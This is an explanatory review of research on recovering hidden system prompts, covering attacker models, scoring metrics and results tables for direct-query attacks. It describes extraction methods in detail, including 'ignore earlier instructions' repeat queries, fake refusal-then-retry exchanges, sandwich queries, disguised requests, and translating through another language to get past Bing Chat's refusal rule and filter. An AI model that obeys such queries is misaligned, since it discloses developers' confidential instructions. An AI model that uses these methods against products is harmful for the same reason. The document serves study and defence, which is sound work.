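# Recovering hidden prompts by adversarial queries and uncertainty-based denoising, and why long prompts are harder

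## Hidden prompts and two ways of recovering them

A hidden prompt is text, invisible to outsiders, that steers a language model's answer. Products built on language models typically use one. The developer writes instructions, the product's software adds them before the customer's message, and the customer sees only the reply.

Researchers have tried two ways of recovering hidden prompts. In direct querying, the attacker sends the deployed model messages, called attack queries, that are meant to make it disclose the prompt. In recovery from outputs, also called inversion, the attacker infers the prompt from the model's ordinary answers. Both methods work better on short prompts than on long ones, and the prompts in real products have become long.

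### What the model reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. All the text the model can read while it does this makes up its input window, or context window. The definition of context in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* is much the same: the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. (Anthropic makes the Claude models, which come up often below because the company publishes some of their prompts.)

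The context window has a limited size. Copes points out in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* that the developer's instructions take up part of it before the user types anything, and that the conversation, uploaded files, search results, tool descriptions and reply must share the rest.

The developer writes the system prompt, and the person using the product types the user prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent adds the user's input to a larger set of instructions and sends everything to the model. InfoQ (2026) lists the parts of the combined prompt: a system message with general rules such as coding standards, a list of tools the agent can call, and an "input" that covers text, images and files, including project notes and details of the local machine that the user may never have typed.

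OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level and tells its models to follow the higher level when two instructions conflict, as it explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But this ranking doesn't separate the system prompt from the user's message. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, note that some models receive the two joined into one string, while others, such as Llama-2-chat, receive special tokens marking where the system prompt starts and stops. In both cases, the model has to process the system prompt to follow it, and it processes the user's message in the same context window.

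### Why developers hide prompts, and how much they publish

Hidden prompts have commercial value because many products run on a model that anyone can rent or download, so the prompt is most of what the developer has added. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone who obtains the prompt can more or less replicate the product. People also buy and sell prompts in marketplaces. A user's prompt can also be hidden from everyone but its author, and recovering it raises a privacy concern. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, point out that it may contain private or identifying information.

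There is also a security reason. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose rules allow detailed answers once the user has established an educational context. An attacker who has read that rule knows to claim an educational purpose.

Companies disagree about how much of this justifies secrecy. As of July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their frontier systems, while xAI had published its Grok models' prompts on GitHub after an incident that May. Anthropic partly discloses the prompts for its consumer apps. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic uses the published version of the core prompt in some chats with web search turned off, and unpublished versions in other chats.

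Outsiders have learned more about what the published prompts omit by asking the models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The answer described further blocks after the core prompt, one for each feature or tool switched on in the session. A model's report about its own context window may be inaccurate, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. Willison had earlier obtained the missing tool descriptions by asking Claude for them.

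Even xAI was not completely open about its prompts. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in February 2025 that the company deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. But in July 2025, Willison could not find in the published prompt history a line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month. A published prompt is therefore useful for checking a recovered one, but extra text in the recovered version is not necessarily wrong.

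### What prompts contain, and how long they run

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, break a present-day system prompt into five kinds of content:

- the role the model should play
- rules for the format of its answers
- descriptions of the tools it can use
- logic, meaning the steps to follow and the conditions that trigger them
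- safety rules

They put together 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest contain only a role and are about 100 tokens long. Synthetic agent prompts, which add format rules, tools and logic, average about 500 tokens. The most complex prompts, collected from commercial services, tend to contain all five kinds of content and run to 4,000 tokens or more.

The core prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), dated 1 September, is a good example of what a system prompt contains. It is about 28,000 characters long, or roughly 7,000 tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. It opens with product facts (model names, settings, where to send billing questions) and goes on to refusals, tone, formatting, users in distress, political even-handedness and the date at which the model's knowledge stops. Much of it is conditional. For instance, the rule on song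 lyrics has Claude decline to reproduce them and keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. There is an exception for songs first published before 1929, but Claude must judge the date by its own knowledge rather than the user's word, and decline if unsure. An attacker who recovered only "no song lyrics" would miss most of this rule.

Prompts were not always like this. Copes counted the words in Anthropic's published prompts and found 114 for Claude Haiku 3 in July 2024 and 3,227 for Claude Opus 5 two years later. The growth was uneven, and recently it has stopped: Opus 4.7, in April 2026, had 3,678. (One prompt from November 2024 is longer than any of these, but it goes over much the same ground twice, once for conversations that include images and once for those that don't.)

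Prompt lengths are harder to establish for coding agents, and the best-known figure for one of them needs correcting. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and their introduction reports that it immediately disclosed its own instructions, 6,973 tokens long. That figure almost certainly combines the prompts of the main agent and four helper agents. Their appendix gives five lengths that add up to exactly 6,973: 1,707 tokens for the main agent, 2,181 for a general-purpose agent, 2,008 for one that runs shell commands, 638 for a planner and 439 for one that explores files. The main prompt is therefore about a quarter of the total. These are also lengths of what the model returned in January 2026, and Zheng and colleagues say that most of the prompts they recovered, across all the systems they tested, are paraphrases.

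The system prompt itself may be the smaller part of what such an agent reads. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a comparison of versions from September 2025, has 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool descriptions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved the instructions for code review and verification into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and the agent now looks up the full definitions of some tools only before using them.

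An agent that loads its instructions piece by piece has no single hidden prompt of fixed length, and a model cannot repeat instructions that are not yet in its context window.

### Two attackers

Two sorts of people might want a hidden prompt, and they have very different access to it.

A user of the product can write into the same window that holds the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe this attacker formally. The service is a function

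f_p(q) = LM(p, q),

where LM is the language model, p the secret prompt and q whatever the user sends. The attacker chooses attack queries a₁, …, a_k, collects the replies, and works out a guess

g = reconstruct(f_p(a₁), …, f_p(a_k)).

Each reply is an extraction, a candidate for the hidden prompt p. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker around a hundred queries and reset the service after each one. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or token probabilities. Their attack begins with a few plain requests for the model to repeat the conversation so far.

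An onlooker, by contrast, has only text that the model produced from somebody else's prompt. Ye and colleagues describe how this could happen in distributed inference, where several parties each host some of a large model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next party. The last party sees a single output but not the prompt, and it cannot send a follow-up query.

If a model f turns a prompt x into an output y, the onlooker wants an inverse of f, a function that takes y and returns something close to x. Outputs contain clues, since they often reuse words from the prompt, but they also lose information permanently. Ye and colleagues give the example of the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2", so an onlooker cannot tell from the answer which one somebody typed.

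Someone trying to recover a hidden prompt can sometimes see token probabilities as well as text, which show how confident the model was in each token. DORY (Gao et al., 2024) uses those probabilities to separate clues about the prompt from noise.

An attacker's access is distinct from the method the attacker uses. A user who can write into the context window can still choose to recover the prompt from outputs, perhaps because the service blocks anything that looks like a request for its instructions. Ye and colleagues also study this case, with an attacker on a web service who appends eight queries to the system prompt and works from the eight answers. They assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model's weights, which is realistic only for models with public weights. The onlooker cannot write into the window and so has to work from outputs.

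Newer products, such as agents that operate a phone or a browser, may hide the model's reasoning and tool calls and show the user only the final action. Li and colleagues treat this as a filter between what the model writes and what an outsider can observe. The user can still add messages to the context window but may see very little of the model's response.

### From leaks to a dispute

Interest in hidden prompts began with users, who posted leaked prompts before anyone measured how reliable the leaks were. Zhang and colleagues trace their attack queries to reports of prompt injection that Simon Willison wrote up in 2022. In prompt injection, a user's message overrides the developer's instructions. The best-known leaks followed in 2023, when a Twitter user claimed to have discovered the prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. Hardly anyone outside the companies could check such claims,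 so Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on eleven models with hidden prompts they already knew, which let them measure whether the attacks worked. Work on recovering prompts from model outputs, including DORY, developed alongside this research.

Ye and colleagues, who proposed their own inversion method in November 2025, dismiss both approaches in one sentence. They write that direct querying relies on a "special assumption that the prompts are hidden within the input window" and that DORY "performs poorly on long, complex prompts". They cite both Zhang and colleagues and Chao and colleagues for adversarial queries, but the Chao paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, is about jailbreaking in general, meaning getting a model to produce what its training should make it refuse.

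The sentence comes from the paper's survey of related work and gives no measurement or citation for either objection. The paper's experiments include direct querying with twelve handwritten strings, but they don't test DORY, so the paper has no result for DORY on prompts of any length. Both objections might still be correct, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

The assumptions also need more precise wording. Read literally, the assumption about the input window always holds, because a prompt outside the window cannot affect the answer. Ye and colleagues presumably mean that the attacker has access to the window, which may not be true.

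The meaning of "long" is no clearer. When Zhang and colleagues assembled one of their test sets in 2023, they excluded conversations of more than 256 tokens as "exceedingly long". When Ye and colleagues tested how prompt length affects their method, only 0.4% of the user prompts were around 120 words long. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 is more than twenty-five times that length.

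## How a recovered prompt is scored

The same recovered prompts can look like a total failure or a near-complete success, depending on the measure. Ye and colleagues ran an earlier inversion method, output2prompt, on 500 synthetic system prompts and scored the results on five measures, each out of 100. The scores were 0.00 for exact match, 21.25 for BLEU, 49.91 for token F1, 79.20 for a model acting as judge, and 91.41 for cosine similarity.

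All five measure fidelity, meaning how closely the guess g matches the true prompt p. Which one matters depends on whether the attacker wants the text itself, a working copy of the product, or the rules the product follows.

### Exact and approximate match

The strictest measures look for the prompt's own wording. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito define exact match as

exact-match(p, g) = 1 if every sentence of p is a substring of g, and 0 otherwise.

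The score for a set of prompts is the percentage that pass. The test checks one sentence at a time, so a guess can pass even if the model opened with a pleasantry, numbered the sentences, changed their order, or put any amount of invented text between them.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) uses "exact match" for a stricter test, in which the whole reply must equal the prompt. It gives an exact-match score of 0.4% for the queries of Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito on a Llama model, while the original paper gives averages of 45% to 60% for three Llama-2 models. The two papers use different models and prompts, and they also seem to define exact match differently, so exact-match scores from different papers are not necessarily comparable.

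Even the gentler version fails a guess over trivia. In one of Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's tests, GPT-4 wrote "You are given a set of words" where the prompt had "You are provided with a set of words", and the guess failed with 95% of the tokens right. They therefore add approximate match:

approx-match(p, g) = 1 if |LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9, and 0 otherwise.

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The bars denote the number of tokens, so the ratio is the guess's recall, the share of the prompt that it recovers.

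A guess within the 10% allowance can still contain an error that matters. Another of their prompts tells the model to label a number "Good" if it is greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess left out "or equal to", which is 3 of the prompt's 33 tokens. It scored 90.9% and passed, although it gives the wrong label for exactly 0.5.

### What length does to a pass rate

Suppose a model copies each sentence correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all n sentences are correct is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 10 sentences and 0.13 for 200. Expected recall is 99% in both cases. The exact-match rate can therefore fall from 90% to 13% even though the model copies each sentence just as accurately. To keep a 90% exact-match rate at 200 sentences, the model could get only about one sentence in 1,900 wrong.

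Approximate match allows more missing text, in absolute terms, as prompts get longer. If the sentences are equally long, a 10-sentence prompt can lose one and still pass, while a 200-sentence prompt can lose 20. A 4,000-token prompt can lose 400 tokens, which could be its entire set of safety rules.

Real errors are not independent. A model that stops halfway loses all the remaining sentences together, and when errors cluster like this, more prompts come through intact than the calculation suggests for the same average accuracy. But the pattern does appear in practice. On three open-weight models, Das and colleagues found that longer system prompts did worse on exact match while cosine similarity and ROUGE-L stayed high. (They also capped replies at 512 tokens, so no prompt longer than that could have matched exactly.)

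### BLEU, ROUGE-L and token F1

Other measures give partial credit. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts short runs of tokens that the guess shares with the prompt:

BLEU = B × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

Here Pₙ is the fraction of the guess's n-token runs that also occur in the prompt, counting each distinct run at most as many times as it occurs there. B is a penalty for short guesses. It equals 1 if the guess is at least as long as the prompt, and exp(1 − |p|/|g|) otherwise.

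ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence again. Recall is R = |LCS|/|p|, precision is P = |LCS|/|g|, and the usual score combines them as

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Token F1 applies the same formula to the tokens the two texts share in any order.

An incomplete guess scores very differently under these formulas. A perfect copy of the first half of a prompt gets 0 on exact match, 37 on BLEU, 50 on ROUGE-L recall and 67 on the ROUGE-L F-score. If the guess contains only the first quarter, BLEU drops to 5.

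Researchers who recover prompts from outputs have relied heavily on this family of measures. *DORY* (2024) reports BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, a related measure that also accepts synonyms, along with a measure of semantic similarity. *PTP* (2026), a newer inversion method, reports much the same measures, and its figures are another reason to check how a paper defines its metrics. For one model it reports 64.77 on exact match and 63.64 on token F1. A prompt that matches exactly has a token F1 of 100, so under the usual definitions the average token F1 can't be lower than the exact-match score.

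All of these scores can be high even when the recovered prompt has the wrong meaning. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction for an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compare a version in which the agent must refuse each of these tasks with one that keeps the meaning but uses tagged fields and different wording, such as "future appointments" for "upcoming meetings".

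| Measure | Reversed instruction | Same meaning, restructured |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The original has 22 tokens and the reversed version has 28. They share a subsequence of 21 tokens, which is all of the original except "should", so the ROUGE-L F-score is 42/50 = 0.84. Recall is 21/22, or 95%, so the reversed instruction would also pass approximate match. BERTScore, which compares tokens by their meaning in context, also gets the ranking wrong, though by a smaller margin.

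This is a single pair of texts, and a model that repeats its prompt is unlikely to insert "refuse to" three times. It probably drops qualifiers like "or equal to" more often.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

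where u and v are the vectors of the prompt and the guess. Rewording costs little on this measure, which is the point of it.

It is hard to know what counts as a high score. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, the paper that introduced output2prompt, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) tried direct querying on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. The recovered prompts averaged 11.1 on BLEU and never matched the originals exactly, yet their cosine similarity was 85.8. Ye and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the same model, with other queries and other user prompts, and got a cosine similarity of 45.62. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.9 that Das and colleagues require for a successful attack, may therefore be strict in one setup and lenient in another.

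A nearly useless guess can also get a high similarity score. One of Li and colleagues' test prompts sets up a stock-control bot with three functions, a rule for when to reorder, and a form for its reports. One attack recovered only the form, filled in with "N/A" and a note that the bot lacked the information. That guess scored 82.91, while one that recovered the functions, the rule and the form scored 85.24.

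Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between success rate and extraction quality. They counted an attack as successful if its extractions were similar enough to one another in embedding space, and by that standard it succeeded on all 41 models they tested. But when they sorted the extractions by quality, 2% were verbatim, 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% had little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines.

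The other way to compare meaning is to ask a language model. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed GPT-4o the original and recovered prompts and asked whether they were likely to produce similar outputs. GPT-4o could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the score is the percentage of "yes" answers.

Judge models vary a lot in how much they lower a similarity score for a small change. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven models pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in one sentence and asked for a similarity score out of 100. Every model's average score rose with the length of the passage. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences that differed by an added "not", GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while the much older GPT-4o gave only 16% a score that high. So replacing GPT-4o with a newer judge could raise a recovery score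 even if the recovered prompts were no better. The judge's instructions also affect the score. With three different sets of instructions, the average score that the open-weight model Gemma 4 gave to negated pairs ranged from 64 to 91.

A 200-sentence system prompt is more than ten times as long as anything in that test, so a single reversed rule would presumably affect the score even less. However, the test used encyclopedia passages rather than prompts, and it measured similarity in meaning, which is not quite what Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov asked about.

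### Structural keywords and behaviour

Li and colleagues propose structural keyword matching as a remedy. A language model reads the true prompt and lists its keywords K: the system's name or role, its specialist terms, and the names of its functions, tools and parameters. It leaves out generic verbs and words of style such as "strictly". The score is then

SKM = 100 × (keywords in K that the guess contains) / |K|.

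This measure separates the two stock-control guesses much better, with 42.85 for the empty form and 100 for the fuller one. But the fuller guess also contained invented duties, such as checking supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, and a recall measure doesn't penalise additions. It would also miss the reversal in the calendar instruction, because that version keeps every word of the original except "should", and so practically all of its keywords.

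Behavioural similarity compares the model's answers instead of the prompts. The tester runs the model with the true prompt and with the guess, sending the same queries each time. For chatbots, Li and colleagues use ten general queries, such as asking what the assistant's role is or how it would respond to an unsafe request, and score the answers by embedding similarity. For agents, they also measure action recall, which checks whether an agent given the recovered prompt takes the same final actions as the original on a set of web tasks. High action recall is much harder to achieve. Most of the attacks they compared produced agents whose written responses resembled the original's but whose actions did not.

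Their last measure, adversarial utility, is how much the success rate of a later attack rises when the attacker has the recovered prompt. A prompt injection against their chatbot worked 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% of the time with prompts recovered by their own method. Prompts recovered by output2prompt raised the rate to 40.67%, even though they contained on average only 0.34% of the structural keywords. When the attacker had a recovered prompt, the injection also changed from telling the model to ignore earlier instructions to asking it to acknowledge the text that followed. Some of the gain may come from this new wording, and a test that paired it with an irrelevant text would have shown how much.

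### One error in a long prompt

Suppose a guess reproduces a 200-sentence prompt perfectly apart from one mistake. The definitions imply roughly the following.

| Measure | Two steps change places | A "not" appears | A tool parameter has the wrong name | A condition disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Passes if both sentences are intact | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approximate match | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
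| BLEU, ROUGE-L | Tiny drop | Tiny drop | Tiny drop | Tiny drop |
| Cosine similarity | Probably a tiny drop | Probably a tiny drop | Probably a tiny drop | Probably a tiny drop |
| Model as judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| Structural keywords | No change | No change | One keyword lost | Usually no change |
| Behaviour | Shows only if a query reaches those steps | Shows only if a query reaches that rule | Shows only if the agent calls the tool | Shows only if a query meets the condition |

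Tool schemas, the formal descriptions of what a tool does and which parameters it takes, are hard to score by overlap. One wrong parameter name can make every call to the tool fail, but it barely changes the score because it is one token among thousands. Boilerplate also repeats from tool to tool, so a guess in the right format overlaps with the original even if it contains nothing specific to that tool.

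Behavioural tests can miss differences between a recovered prompt and the original, because ten general queries can test only a few of the rules in a long prompt. For example, they would not reveal whether a copy of Claude's prompt had kept the exception for songs published before 1929.

### Which measure for which purpose

Word-based measures are right for someone who wants the text itself to publish or resell. For a long prompt, reporting recall and listing the missing sentences is more informative than giving a pass or fail.

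Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov say that cloning an app doesn't require exact extraction, since a prompt with the same overall meaning will do, and they treat cosine similarity as the measure closest to the attacker's aim. That measure is reasonable for a short persona prompt, but it looks too generous for an agent with tools, because many of Li and colleagues' copies sounded right and then did the wrong thing. For these agents, action recall on realistic tasks is the better test.

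None of these measures properly tests whether an attacker has learned the rules. A proper test would list the rules in the true prompt and check whether the guess has the right condition, exceptions and direction for each one. An overall score can mislead because a guess with 99% recall may still have the crucial rule backwards, and a low-scoring guess may contain the one exception an attacker needs.

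## Asking a deployed model to repeat its prompt

Much of what researchers know about direct querying builds on an attack that Zhang and colleagues first posted in July 2023. With only ordinary access to the product, the attacker looks for a message that makes the model write out its hidden prompt.

### The queries

Zhang and colleagues wrote five attack queries by hand. The simplest asks which sentences the model has seen. Another tells the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, and a third does the same after telling it to ignore earlier instructions. Of the other two, one supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, and the other contains an invented exchange in which the assistant refuses and the user pleasantly asks again. These five queries were enough to extract most of the prompts in the development set.

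GPT-4 then paraphrased these five queries to produce 100 more. The attacker sent all 105 in separate conversations, so no query could build on an earlier answer. Running the full set against GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt, but that adds up over thousands of prompts, so the attacker sent GPT-4 only the 15 queries that had worked best in development.

Each query yields one extraction, and the attacker has to choose one as the guess. A second, smaller model makes this choice by estimating how much of the prompt each extraction contains, given all the others. The success rates count only one guess per prompt, so a perfect extraction doesn't count unless the smaller model selects it.

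### Why asking works

The model receives the hidden prompt and the attack query in the same context window, and it has been trained to carry out requests about text it can see, such as summarising, translating or correcting a passage. Repeating a passage is an easier task of the same kind, and by default a hidden prompt is no harder to repeat than a pasted email. Das and colleagues also attribute the leaks mainly to instruction-following. They add that some models may not have been trained on malicious requests, which would make it hard for those models to tell an attack from a legitimate question.

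Some extractions show how little the model separates its prompt from the attack query. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had a two-sentence prompt about counting anagrams. It returned a numbered list in which the first two items were the prompt's sentences and the next two were sentences from the attack query.

A model also needs some means of copying a text accurately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for it in the attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token in the window influences the processing of another. They gave each head a score:

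α = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)^(1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the prompt, and a_t is the head's attention weight between the t-th token of the prompt and the same token in the answer. Because the score is a geometric mean, a few weights near zero lower it sharply. A high score means the head attends to the prompt from beginning to end as the model writes it out.

Liang and colleagues compared three perfect extractions with three complete failures. In the successful cases, eight to ten attention heads scored far above the rest, and they were largely the same heads for different prompts. Liang and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of copying in pre-training, before they are trained to follow instructions, and that certain queries activate it. The comparison covers only six cases, and the researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether the copying stopped. Consistent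 with their idea, Pythia models, which were not trained to follow instructions, also leaked prompts in another test, and the larger ones leaked more.

Repeating a prompt seems to require both the ability to copy text and a tendency to do so on request. A developer can't easily remove the ability, since a model that couldn't copy would be useless for editing a document or quoting a source. Training against leaks mostly aims to reduce the tendency.

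### What the attack recovered

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models: Alpaca-7B, five versions of Vicuna, three sizes of Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The secret prompts came from three collections:

- Unnatural Instructions, 500 short task descriptions that a language model had written
- ShareGPT, the opening messages of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared, such as a request for a haiku about a programming language
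- Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, 153 descriptions of a role for the model to play, such as a food critic

The paper gives the size of the ShareGPT test set as 200 prompts. This is probably a mistake, because all of its ShareGPT success rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 prompts but not 200.

The table has results for six of the eleven models. Each cell gives the percentage of approximate matches (at least 90% of the prompt's tokens), then the percentage of exact matches.

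| Model | Unnatural | ShareGPT | Awesome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6 / 45.0 | 72.4 / 41.0 | 77.8 / 60.1 | 67.9 / 48.7 |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 98.6 / 63.4 | 87.2 / 28.8 | 96.7 / 35.3 | 94.2 / 42.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 99.4 / 84.0 | 85.2 / 35.4 | 76.5 / 14.4 | 87.0 / 44.6 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8 / 88.0 | 91.8 / 43.2 | 94.1 / 47.7 | 95.2 / 59.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.8 / 74.6 | 85.6 / 40.8 | 81.0 / 24.8 | 87.5 / 46.7 |
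| GPT-4 | 76.2 / 70.0 | 87.6 / 52.0 | 94.1 / 68.0 | 86.0 / 63.3 |

On approximate match, the eleven models' averages range from 67.9% for Alpaca to 95.2% for the largest Llama-2-chat. These rates are high for an attack that only asks the model to repeat its prompt. However, none of the prompts told the model to keep anything secret, so the test measured how often the attack works when the developer takes no precautions.

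The gap between approximate and exact recovery depends heavily on the kind of prompt. For Llama-2-chat-7B, it is 15 points on the task descriptions and 62 points on the role descriptions. The attack recovered about 117 of the 153 role descriptions at least approximately, but only 22 exactly. In the remaining 95 or so, the guess had nearly all the text but altered at least one sentence. Role descriptions tend to have more sentences than task descriptions, so there are more chances to get one wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because an older 13-billion-parameter Vicuna reproduced 85.0% of the role descriptions exactly but only 56.2% of the ShareGPT messages.

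GPT-4 behaved differently on the task descriptions. Its two scores there are only 6 points apart, so when it leaked a prompt it usually did so word for word, and otherwise it revealed much less. Some attacks may have failed because GPT-4 took the query as input for its task. This probably happened when a hidden prompt told it to read a text and decide who was speaking, since it answered the attack query by pointing out that there was no text and asking for one. GPT-4's lower score may also be partly due to its facing 15 queries instead of 105.

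Separating the system prompt from the user's message did little to prevent leaks. Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all receive the two separately, and they still leaked approximate copies of between 86.0% and 95.2% of prompts. Choosing tokens more randomly didn't help much either. In the main tests, the model always chose its most probable token. When Zhang and colleagues let three of the models sample more freely, the success rate for Llama-2-chat-70B changed by less than a percentage point on every set of prompts, and the largest drop for any model was 12 points.

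It is less clear whether better models leak more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between a model's leak rate and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but with eleven models this could easily be due to chance. Within the Llama-2-chat family, the rate rose with model size, from 87.0% to 92.3% to 95.2%.

Someone copying a service needs to know its underlying model as well as its prompt, and a good guess at the prompt helps identify the model. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 services on six models, ran each recovered prompt on all six, and chose the model whose answers most resembled those of the service. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

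### Short prompts only

This study is poor evidence about long prompts. Zhang and colleagues dropped ShareGPT conversations of more than 256 tokens, and the other two collections contain task descriptions of a few sentences and role descriptions of about a paragraph. Across all their extractions, the correlation between prompt length and the share of tokens recovered was −0.07, and they conclude that longer prompts are only marginally harder to extract. That may hold within the range they tested, but the core prompt of Claude Fable 5.1 is roughly 7,000 tokens, about 27 times the ShareGPT limit.

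Zhang and colleagues also attacked real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat had instructions to refuse any discussion of its rules, and it apparently also had a filter that blocked the prompt's own wording in English. They got around both by asking for the prompt in another language and translating the answer back. The text they recovered has dozens of rules covering the product's tools, tone, output format and limits, and is much longer than any prompt in the test sets. They had no original to compare it with, so the study has no success rate for its longest prompt.

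### Open and disguised requests

Later researchers divide attack queries into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit query asks for the prompt outright, while an implicit query disguises the request, for example as a repetition exercise or a template for the model to complete. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this division and includes questions that quote the model's rules among the implicit queries.

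Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds on ten models. The following figures are the percentages of prompts the attack recovered with at least 90% similarity.

| Model | Explicit queries | Implicit queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 80 | 68 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 38 | 26 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 46 | 57 |

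Llama-2 leaked far more in response to disguised requests than to open ones. Its training had evidently taught it to refuse open requests for its instructions, but not to recognise the same request in another form. Liang and colleagues argue that newer models generally have this weakness, and the GPT-4-turbo results are consistent with this. But the two earlier versions of GPT-4 leaked more in response to open requests.

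### Newer models

In 2025, Das and colleagues designed three kinds of query based on techniques people use to get better answers from models. The first gives step-by-step instructions for producing the system prompt. The second shows examples of good and bad responses. The third is a sandwich query, which places the request between two harmless questions and ends with a reminder to print the text verbatim without any introduction.

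They tried all three on five models and three sets of prompts, again without telling the models to keep the prompt secret. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three sets. An answer counts as a success if its cosine similarity to the prompt is at least 0.9.

| Model | Step by step | Examples | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 93.0–99.0% | 67.5–92.1% | 67.3–95.4% |
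| Falcon-3 | 75.5–92.9% | 53.5–87.3% | 74.0–95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 83.5–87.5% | 68.0–78.6% | 81.9–89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 45.5–96.9% | 60.0–99.2% | 87.0–99.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5–80.0% | 40.9–65.0% | 28.7–63.0% |

GPT-4.1, released in 2025, was the hardest target, though it still leaked a good share of its prompts. On every set of prompts, the sandwich had the best or joint best result against GPT-4 and the worst against GPT-4.1. A fixed list of queries can evidently go out of date when a new version of a model is released.

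Das and colleagues give the 2023 queries an exact-match rate of only 0.4% on a Llama model, against 87.4% for their own step-by-step query. But they took the 0.4% from a paper published in 2024 and did not rerun those queries on their own models, so the comparison is weak evidence that the 2023 queries have also gone out of date.

Li and colleagues ran simple fixed queries on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, combining open requests with requests to repeat the instructions several times. Over their 150 prompts, the average ROUGE-L score was 18.31 and the average similarity in meaning was 49.82. ROUGE-L scores can't go below zero, and their standard deviation was 29.22, larger than the average, so most of the extractions must have been nearly useless and a minority fairly good. For the stock-control bot, GPT-4o only offered to help with inventory questions if the user supplied a product code, much as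 GPT-4 had asked for its missing text.

These scores are far below those of 2023, but the prompts were also harder. Some included defences, and some ran to 4,000 tokens or more. The averages alone don't show how much of the drop came from harder prompts and how much from improvements in the model.

One rival attack in the same comparison supplies the likely first words of a system prompt and asks what comes next. This helped a little, raising semantic similarity to 60.90 but barely changing ROUGE-L.

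### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI tests its models for this weakness in a stricter setting, where the system message forbids disclosure and the user tries to obtain the exact text. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the two open-weight models resisted in 83.2% and 88.1% of cases, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini, a closed model.

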